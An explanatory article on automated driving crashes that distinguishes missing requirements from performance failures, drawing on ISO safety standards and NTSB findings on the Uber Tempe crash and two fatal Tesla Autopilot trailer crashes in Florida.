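# Automated driving incidents traced to situations missing from the requirements

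## Requirements, operating domains and learned driving software

Automated driving is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Investigators and manufacturers have traced some of its crashes and traffic violations to specification gaps, meaning that the developers' requirements for the situation were missing, wrong or contradictory. A vehicle that met all the requirements would still have had the incident. In a performance failure, by contrast, a sound requirement covered the situation but the system did not meet it.

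An older finding is that most software accidents stem from flawed requirements. The claim under examination extends this to vehicles that learn to drive from data. According to the claim, most failures of these vehicles are caused by specification gaps, because nobody has written down what the vehicles should do in situations missing from their training data.

### A police officer at a red light

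Suppose two cars have collided at a city junction. The light is red, but a police officer waves the first car in the queue through. A human driver would go, because US traffic codes put an officer's direction above the light and most drivers know this.

A vehicle with no driver goes only if its software produces that behaviour. A requirement is a statement, specific enough to build and test against, of what the system must do in a given situation, and "obey the police" does not qualify. A usable version, with numbers invented for illustration, might read:

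> When a uniformed officer in or beside the junction signals the vehicle's lane to proceed, that signal overrides the red light. The vehicle shall yield to anyone already in its path and cross at no more than 15 km/h. If the vehicle cannot determine within five seconds that the officer is addressing its lane, it shall stay behind the stop line and request remote assistance.

A test team can stage this with an actor and a temporary light, and get a clear pass or fail. The team would also soon find situations the text omits, such as a road worker with a paddle, a passer-by in a reflective vest who has started helping, an officer who waves the car onto the wrong side of the road, or one who waves and then raises a palm when the car is halfway across. Without the words about overriding the light, the new requirement would also contradict the one that requires the vehicle to stop at every red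 light. A gap is a rule conflict when two requirements, each sensible alone, call for different actions and no priority between them is right for the case.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses nearly the same scene in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An officer giving hand signals at a collision is its example of situations "far outside" the standard training data. The remedy it describes is a large model with enough general knowledge to interpret the officer, rather than an extra rule.

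### The driving software and who writes it

Engineers usually split the driving task into perception, prediction and planning. In a Waymo talk written up by AI Engineer (2025), perception works out the current state of the world, prediction forecasts future states, and planning chooses turns, acceleration and steering. At the junction, perception has to find the officer and the position of the officer's arm, prediction has to forecast that the cross traffic will wait, and planning has to produce a path around the wreckage.

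Many robotaxis also use a high-definition map, which records lanes, stop lines and signals in advance. Waymo treats the map as one more input alongside the sensor data, so that the onboard computer can devote its processing to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map cannot show an officer directing traffic. When the software cannot resolve a scene, the vehicle can request remote assistance by sending camera images and a question to a person in an operations centre, who answers the question or suggests a path. In Waymo's service, the onboard software keeps driving meanwhile.

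Ten years ago, automated driving systems used machine learning for much of their perception, and engineers wrote most of the rest by hand. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov credited transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with extending machine learning from perception to predicting what other road users will do and planning the vehicle's own path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company dropped its explicit modules because "codifying human values was really difficult." Dolgov told the same newsletter that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Both men have an interest in making their products sound modern, but they concede that their engineers could not write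 down all of the driving behaviour.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current driving software, which uses three neural networks. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other learned representations, fast enough for the car to react immediately. The second, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that call for general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire, and the model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around even though the lane beside the fire may be physically clear. The third network, the decoder, uses the output of the other two to generate predictions and candidate trajectories. Engineers train all three together, so that errors in the final trajectory also adjust the earlier networks.

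It is harder to establish what people still write by hand. According to the 2025 account, a separate onboard validation layer verifies each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's 2026 post adds that this layer checks plans against physical constraints and traffic laws. The post calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, although such checks seem suited to hand-written rules. Neither post gives the share that people wrote.

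A decade earlier, the safety engineers Koopman and Wagner had recommended a stricter separation. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), they proposed letting the learned component drive while a monitor built without machine learning shuts it down whenever its output leaves a safe envelope. They would assign every safety requirement to the monitor. They added that its designers need to be clever in defining "safe", which is still a specification problem, though a smaller one.

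### Levels, operating domain and the place to stop

SAE International, the engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and ISO (2022) reproduces the scale in its standard ISO 21448 as a table dividing the driving tasks between driver and system. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, responds to objects and events, and takes over when something goes wrong. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example of this kind of driver assistance. At Level 4, where Waymo's robotaxis operate, the system does all of these tasks, including the response when something goes wrong, but only in limited conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system, or ADS, for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task.

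The level of automation determines who has to respond to the officer's hand signal. A Level 2 developer can leave the signal out of the requirements and assign it to the human driver, but a Level 4 developer has nobody in the car to assign it to. The Level 2 choice is legitimate as long as the driver is watching, and ISO treats a driver falling asleep at Level 2 as a reasonably foreseeable misuse that the developer has to consider.

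A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of limits within which it works. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* quotes SAE's longer definition, which lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The manufacturer sets these limits. According to the industry consortium AVSC, the domain is so much a part of the product's design that it does not lend itself to specification from outside. ISO defines the domain as the conditions under which a system is "designed to function" and notes that "designed" here means "specified". The ODD is therefore itself a specification and, like any other, can leave situations out. A domain defined as "city streets, up to 70 km/h, day and night, no snow" includes the junction with the officer, but nothing in that definition would have prompted anyone to think of the officer.

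When a vehicle leaves its domain or detects a problem it cannot handle, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state (usually a stop) that lowers risk when the trip cannot continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary on the term's ambiguity. A car could stop on the shoulder or in a live freeway lane, where it may have exchanged one hazard for another. Koopman and Wagner reasoned that the requirements for a "safing mission" should be easier to write than those for driving, because getting to the roadside or stopping in lane takes a few seconds. Even if they are easier to write, these requirements must still specify when the car should not pull over.

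### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Road vehicle engineers work with two main safety standards, and the difference between them is close to the difference at issue here.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a coding error that sends the wrong command to the brakes. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it.

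A vehicle can behave dangerously even when every component is working. ISO 21448 addresses such cases, and the standard's subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO says possible causes include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness to varied conditions, and unexpected results from decision-making algorithms, and that these matter particularly in systems that use machine learning. The 2022 edition covers Levels 1 to 5, as well as remote assistance wherever a message from the back office can affect what the vehicle does and lead to a hazard.

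The standard divides these "functional insufficiencies" into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One of ISO's examples is a specification that omits an unusual road sign, so the system cannot process the sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two types as incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

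Neither kind of insufficiency causes harm until a condition in the driving scene, called a triggering condition, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes hard because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition.

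Suppose an automated car stays stopped at a red light while an officer waves it through and an ambulance waits behind it. If the requirements covered only stopping at red lights, the specification was insufficient. If they also covered the officer's signals, but low sun hid the officer's arm from the cameras, the performance was insufficient. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so telling them apart takes deliberate tests.

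ISO's two categories do not exactly match specification gaps and performance failures. A coding error that makes a vehicle fail to meet a sound requirement is a performance failure as defined above, but it falls under ISO 26262. ISO also treats the detailed requirements that engineers derive for individual components as part of the specification, so a specification can have a gap at the component level even when the rule for the whole vehicle is sensible.

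SOTIF analysis then sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Once somebody has thought of the officer, the scene is known and hazardous, and engineers can change the design until the scene is no longer hazardous. The unknown hazardous area is the difficult one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk, so a small unknown area can still contain the worst danger. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the standard offers no way to measure how large the hazardous set is. The standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating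 the remaining risk.

Statistical testing requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving. If critical crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving *t* miles without one is e^(−λt). Koopman and Wagner took λ from New York's medallion taxis, which had seven critical crashes in 2015 over roughly 941 million miles, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet is at least as good, a developer would need 401 million miles without a critical crash, about three times the average distance between crashes. For 99% confidence the figure is 617 million. Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in August 2026, but its software kept changing, whereas the calculation assumes a constant crash rate. Even a completed test would only set an upper limit on the crash rate, without identifying which situation the requirements had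 missed.

### Training data as an unwritten specification

Both standards grew out of a process in which engineers refine requirements step by step into code and check each step against the previous one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what happens to this process when a trained model replaces the code. ISO 26262 assumes that each component's behaviour is fully specified. Using a training set in place of a specification breaks this assumption, because the set holds only some of the inputs the component will receive and may under-represent the dangerous ones, which tend to be rare. Training does not check the model either, because any training set produces a model that is correct with respect to that set, within the limits of the learning method.

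Koopman and Wagner had already said more bluntly that the training data forms the "de facto requirements". The data shapes the software's behaviour, including behaviour nobody intended to require. If the human drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs and a developer trains a model to reproduce their driving, rolling through stop signs is in effect the requirement.

If a programmer forgets that a police officer may direct traffic through a red light, a reviewer can still find the gap by reading the rules for red lights, seeing "stop", and asking about exceptions. A trained network has no such list of rules to review, and nothing states which situations its training data lacks. Its developers can search the data for officers at red lights, but only after somebody has thought of that situation. They also cannot safely reason from similar cases because, as Koopman and Wagner warned,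 a learned model may not respond in the same way to scenes that people regard as "almost the same".

Learned systems can still have requirements. Salay and colleagues point out that developers can state and trace high-level ones, such as "identify pedestrians", and can write careful requirements for the data. The deeper problem, they argue, is that nobody can completely define a pedestrian in writing. People learn the category partly from examples, so a machine may have to do the same. Partial specifications, such as that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, can still catch some errors. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar difficulty. They struggled to write requirements for perception in advance and relied on scenarios and operating domains instead. They also found it hard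 to specify edge cases and to detect when a vehicle has left its operating domain.

A model whose training data included no officers directing traffic at a red light may still respond sensibly to one, because it learned about officers and gestures from other examples. Waymo is relying on its vision-language model to do this. But a sensible response is not guaranteed, and without a requirement that states the right response, testers have nothing to check the model's behaviour against.

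A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, is intended to bring the data under control. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says it shifts attention from the implementation to the data and tooling. The paper also criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, because developers of Level 3 systems do not have such targets. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) list common data requirements: a minimum number of distinct traffic lights and signs, set amounts of driving at night and in cities, and a range of weather and countries. These requirements are useful, but a dataset could meet all of them without including a case where an officer overrules a traffic light.

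### Who investigates, and what a recall involves

In the United States, evidence on incidents comes mainly from three kinds of public body. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates a small number of road crashes in depth. It publishes its evidence, a finding of probable cause, and recommendations that it cannot enforce.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, and it releases the data. It also opens defect investigations and publishes its letters requesting information from manufacturers and its closing summaries.

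States control which automated vehicles may use their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues and suspends permits for driverless vehicles and has published companies' collision reports, while the Public Utilities Commission licenses paid passenger service. Many other states require far less, so the public record is most detailed in California.

A recall begins when a manufacturer decides, on its own or under pressure from NHTSA, that its product has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to send NHTSA a filing describing the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update, which the company sends over the air or installs at its own depots. A robotaxi operator may have finished updating its fleet before the public hears of the recall.

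These filings are among the best evidence available, because the chronology often shows when a company first noticed a behaviour and what it then changed. But the manufacturer writes them, and the legal term "defect" covers both a missing requirement and one the software failed to meet. A manufacturer may write that the software "could" enter a closed road without indicating whether any requirement had ever prohibited it.

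## How to tell a missing requirement from a failure to perform

Incident records usually describe what a vehicle did, but rarely what its developers required it to do. To tell whether a requirement was missing, an outsider needs narrower categories than "gap" and "failure", and tests that work on incomplete evidence.

### Five kinds of specification gap

The simplest gap is a missing situation. The developers wrote requirements for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the vehicle meets a loose horse.

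A missing response occurs when the developers anticipated a situation and the software recognises it, but no requirement specifies what the vehicle should do next. For example, a robotaxi might detect and record that a passenger has opened a door at 30 km/h, but have no requirement to slow down.

A wrong assumption is harder to spot, because a requirement exists and looks complete. For example, the requirements might let a vehicle pass close to any parked car with an empty driver's seat, on the assumption that the parked car will not move. But on a steep street, the parked car could roll if its handbrake failed.

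Two reasonable safety rules can conflict. Suppose one rule forbids a vehicle from stopping on a railway crossing, and another requires it to stop for anyone in the road ahead. If a pedestrian steps out while the vehicle is on the tracks, it cannot obey both. Always ranking one rule above the other would not help, because the right choice depends on whether a train is coming.

The last kind is a known limit that nothing enforces. Uber's test cars in Arizona were an example in 2018. The company had ruled out automated driving in heavy rain and snow, but according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software checked only that the car was on a mapped route. The human operator was responsible for avoiding bad weather. Such software could drive in heavy snow and still meet every requirement placed on it.

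Some researchers use the broader term "semantic gap" for any discrepancy between the functionality developers intend and what they specify. *Safe AI* (2022) traces it to three sources: an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer to the machine of decisions that people would otherwise make by intuition or ethical judgement. The paper describes the properties involved in the third source as impossible to specify, which would mean that writing more rules cannot close every gap.

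### Causes that are not specification gaps

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) classifies a radar with too short a range as a performance limit, and an incomplete rule for a cruise control system's following distance as a gap in the requirements. Either could lead to the same rear-end collision.

Component faults, such as a dead sensor or a frozen computer, form a separate category because engineers fix them by adding a backup part or a fault monitor, without changing the driving rules.

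Human and organisational failures occur when people or companies do not do the work assigned to them. For example, a test operator looks at a phone, or a manager never checks whether operators are watching the road. These failures often accompany a technical failure, because the human was there to catch it.

### Three tests

Under the coverage test, an event involves a gap in the requirements if no requirement, at the level engineers build and test against, covered the situation. To cover a situation, a requirement has to name both the circumstances and the response.

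The compliance test is to imagine the same scene with a vehicle that meets every requirement. If that vehicle would still crash, the specification was at fault. This test catches wrong assumptions and rule conflicts, which the coverage test misses because some requirement did apply. It is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what the imaginary vehicle would have done.

The remedy test is based on what the developer changed after the incident. A new rule or operating limit suggests a missing requirement, while a change that only improves accuracy suggests a failure to perform. The test has some basis in engineering practice. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that developers usually close semantic gaps by extending what the system does, such as by adding services or operating modes.

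The remedy test is still the weakest of the three, because developers choose remedies for many reasons besides the cause of the crash. A company whose cameras miss pedestrians in the rain can ban driving in the rain within days, while better cameras might take a year. The new limit makes the crash look like the result of a missing requirement, even though the cause was poor perception. The opposite error is just as easy with learned components. Retraining a network on a situation that its data lacked looks like an accuracy fix, but the training data was serving as the requirement, so the retraining added a missing requirement. Companies also tend to release many changes at once. The test is useful mainly because recall filings must describe the remedy, whereas the original requirements usually stay private.

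### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. A test operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from data that Uber supplied. It is one of the most detailed public accounts of how driving software behaved in a fatal crash.

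| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | None |
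| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ends suppression, sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

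According to the final report, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. News coverage of the preliminary report, such as Fortune (2018), gave 1.3 seconds.

The predicted paths kept resetting because the software discarded an object's tracked positions whenever its classification changed. The software predicted each path by combining those positions with a typical goal for the object's class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a lane. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it had been detecting something moving steadily across the road for three seconds, but it treated the object as a new, stationary bicycle. Objects classified as "other" had no goal. The software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

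A separate set of rules governed hard braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration, or a rate of change in deceleration (jerk) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

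A component fault can be ruled out, as the software recorded no sensor or system failures on the trip.

By the coverage test, Uber's design partly provided for pedestrians crossing mid-block but had no provision for a person whose classification kept changing. The software could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from the person's observed speed as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The report's best-known finding, that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," leaves out this partial coverage.

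The NTSB also explains the misclassification in two ways. One passage attributes it to the missing crosswalk and the lack of provision for jaywalkers. The later analysis instead gives three joint reasons for the wrong path prediction: the software could not identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, and it had no jaywalking goal to assign. The later account fits the described software better, because the software assigned goals after classifying an object, so a missing goal should not have prevented correct classification.

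The compliance test gives different results for different stages of the crash. A system that recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout would probably have predicted her path from her speed and braked in time. The misclassification was therefore a performance failure if Uber required the system to recognise pedestrians reliably, but neither report quotes such a requirement. The final 1.2 seconds point more clearly to a missing requirement, because the software followed its braking rules and the car still hit her at 39 mph.

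Those rules were based on the wrong assumption that an attentive operator would take over. The software alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, one second after it began to suppress braking. Removing the pause would not have been enough to fix this, because with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s² of deceleration, and the car had 1.2 seconds before impact.

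Uber's remedies suggest that the fault lay mostly in the specification. The company added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians, kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and removed the pause in braking. It also allowed hard braking to soften a collision and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. But when Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Because both the classification accuracy and the rules had improved, the simulation cannot show which mattered more. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of its technical changes before the crash.

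The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road while her phone distracted her. Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other. When Thatcham Research, a British testing body, restaged the crash with a standard Volvo XC90, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

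Tempe therefore involved at least two specification gaps, one in path prediction and one in emergency braking, along with a probable performance failure in classification and serious human and organisational failures. Published accounts emphasise different causes. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) identifies the lack of provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks as the main cause. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a breakdown between perceiving and acting, made worse by weak oversight. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the failure to brake to Uber's disabling of emergency braking. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) notes that the police at first blamed Herzberg, and that Volvo pointed to the deactivation of its collision avoidance system.

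### Objections to the distinction

One could argue that no driving system has ever had a missing requirement of this kind, because every developer requires its vehicles not to hit people. On this view, Tempe and every other injury crash were performance failures.

Nobody can build from this rule because it does not specify how far ahead the software must recognise a pedestrian, how hard the car may brake, or what to do when a collision is unavoidable. Uber's engineers had to settle all of those points, and their answers failed. For testing, a rule that vague is little better than none. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) argues that without requirements, "any system behavior is acceptable".

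Whether an incident counts as a missing requirement or a failure to perform depends on the level of detail, which is why *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) analyses the whole vehicle and its components separately. At Tempe, "brake for pedestrians in the road" would be a sound rule for the vehicle, and the vehicle failed to meet it. The missing requirement was at the component level, in the rules for predicting paths. A claim that a requirement was missing should therefore state the level. The useful level is the most general one at which a test team could stage the scene and get a clear pass or fail.

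Hindsight is a more serious problem, because after any crash somebody can write the rule that would have prevented it and call that rule missing. One safeguard is to ask what the developer knew beforehand. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting people who crossed mid-block, and its training prepared operators for jaywalkers. The company had thought of the situation and relied on the human operator alone to handle it. The gap in the requirements was therefore foreseeable. Foreseeability bears on blame, but a requirement can be missing even if nobody could have foreseen the need for it.

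Another safeguard is to ask whether the proposed rule would have made sense before the crash, across all the other scenes a vehicle meets. "Brake hard whenever an object's classification changes" might have saved Herzberg, but it would also have caused the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid. Keeping an object's past positions passes this check much more easily. Removing the braking pause is harder to judge. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

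In practice, outsiders rarely see the specification. The Tempe crash is unusual because federal investigators obtained a description of the design. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the public received a redacted technical analysis of the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Researchers also lack public failure logs from automated cars, so *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used 1,500 dashcam videos from human-driven cars instead.

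Public rules can partly replace the missing documents. *ACAV* (2024), a method for analysing recordings of automated vehicle accidents, takes its specifications from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, and uses them to find the moments that may have contributed to a crash. This can show that a vehicle broke a rule of the road, but not whether its developer had made that rule a requirement. Requirements can also miss situations if they assume that everyone obeys traffic law. Such requirements would have left out Herzberg, whose crossing violated Arizona statutes.

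When the record doesn't contain the answer, the correct classification is "unknown". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instructs its coders, who classify crashes from short written narratives, to code only what the text supports and otherwise answer "unknown". Its scoring counts abstention as correct when the narrative doesn't provide an answer.

Finally, one event can have both causes. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) found an example in simulations of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Low sun blinds the camera, and the perception software correctly reports that it is very uncertain where the vehicle ahead is. The planning software makes poor use of that uncertainty and accelerates into the vehicle. The blinded camera is a performance limit, while the planner arguably lacked a proper response to the reported uncertainty. Examining perception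 or planning alone would have missed the failure. This is a reason to label causes rather than whole incidents, and to allow several labels per incident. The shares of incidents caused by missing requirements and by performance failures can then add up to more than 100%.

### Published schemes and how well raters agree

ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance, which is the closest published distinction to the one used here. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies.

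Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, decided against using ISO's split at all. They considered the two types too diverse to classify comprehensively, and noted that finding root causes takes detailed knowledge of a system's internal parts. They classified the visible error instead. From California's disengagement reports for 2021 and about ten hours of public road-test video, they drew up 16 types of error in four groups:

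- the software's model of the world, such as a missed object or a wrong predicted trajectory
- traffic rules, such as a misread sign or a right-of-way violation
- the motion plan, such as an unsafe or indecisive path
- the operating domain, such as a wrong judgement of the weather

An observer can apply this scheme by comparing the display in the cabin with the street, but the scheme leaves out requirements. The observer would record the Tempe crash as a wrong classification and a wrong trajectory, with no indication that Uber had designed the system to discard the tracking history.

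*ROCAS* (2024) comes closer to making the distinction, with the advantage that its accidents are simulated and its software is open to inspection. It traces each accident to perception or planning and, where it can, to a particular setting, such as the distance at which the car yields. Some accidents were not caused by a setting, and the paper attributes these to features that nobody had implemented, such as measures to avoid a sideways collision. A wrong setting could still be either a missing requirement or a failure to perform, depending on whether the engineers had specified the value.

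Studies of crash reports mostly classify crashes by outcome. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes several that look for common crash patterns. One found that the most representative pattern was an automated vehicle stopping suddenly and getting hit. The sudden stop could come from a false detection or from a requirement to stop whenever the software is unsure.

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

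κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, asked four crash experts to read 50 police narratives of ordinary crashes and decide whether each crash was related to an intersection. Pairs of experts agreed about 62.5% of the time. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, then kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.125/0.5, or 0.25. The paper reports this value, but it also reports 0.58 for agreement between the experts, and both 0.20 and 0.52 for a related measure across all four. These figures conflict, so the study is weak evidence for any particular value. Individual experts matched the official label in only 49% to 67% of cases, though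 some labels may have been wrong. In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives* (2025), kappa among experts and computer models ranged from −0.012 to 0.461.

Agreement was much higher in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Two of its authors labelled each of 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and kappa stayed above 0.8. Both had worked on the two projects and could read the code that each fix changed, whereas the crash experts had a few dozen words from a police officer. Neither group had to decide whether a requirement was missing. That is harder to judge than whether a crash happened at an intersection, and most outsiders must judge it from documents more like the police narrative than the code.

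## Tesla driver assistance and trailers crossing the road

Two Tesla drivers died in Florida, almost three years apart, when each car drove under the side of a trailer crossing the road. Both drivers were using Autopilot, which combines a cruise control that slows for vehicles ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla knew that the system could not handle crossing traffic and warned owners in the manual, but the software let drivers switch Autopilot on anyway.

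### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof, and the driver died.

The highway has two lanes in each direction and a median about 60 feet wide, but side roads, businesses and private driveways open directly onto it. The weather was clear and the sun was behind the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet away, which gave them up to 10.4 seconds to react.

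The Tesla driver's last input was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the impact. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime.

The car's data contains no sign that the car detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on, but neither activated. Investigators could not check what the car's camera had recorded of the trailer, because the images they recovered from it came from an earlier, unrelated event.

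The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph, where the limit is 55. A truck leaving a farm's private driveway slowed at the stop sign but did not fully stop, then began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver.

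This highway was also divided, with two lanes each way. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* counts 34 intersecting roads and private driveways, and 17 median crossovers, in the five miles around the site. That is one road or driveway every 780 feet on average, or about every eight seconds at the car's speed. Security staff at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance each day.

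The driver took this route to work daily. He switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away, and the car gave no collision warning.

The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. This time it also found that Tesla contributed to the crash by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA contributed by not developing a way to verify that manufacturers set such limits.

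### What Tesla had designed the car to brake for

In 2016, emergency braking systems mainly addressed rear-end collisions. Tesla's system monitored for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed its collision warning or emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed.

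Independent evidence supports Tesla's claim that its emergency braking was never meant to handle crossing traffic, a claim the company had an obvious interest in making while under investigation. After Williston, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none claimed that its emergency braking through model year 2016 could handle crossing-path collisions. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. According to the NTSB, the Tesla's braking prevented most of the rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing straight ahead or turning left across its path. In earlier research on automatic braking, NHTSA had been unable to validate tests for those two situations.

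In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without finding a defect. It also reported no incidents "in which the systems did not perform as designed." This is close to an official statement that the software had met its requirements, even though a driver might have expected the car to stop for a truck.

### A limit in the manual but not in the software

In the Model S owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as suitable only for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. By the time of the Delray Beach report, Tesla's published conditions also specified areas with no cross traffic. Both highways were outside this operational design domain.

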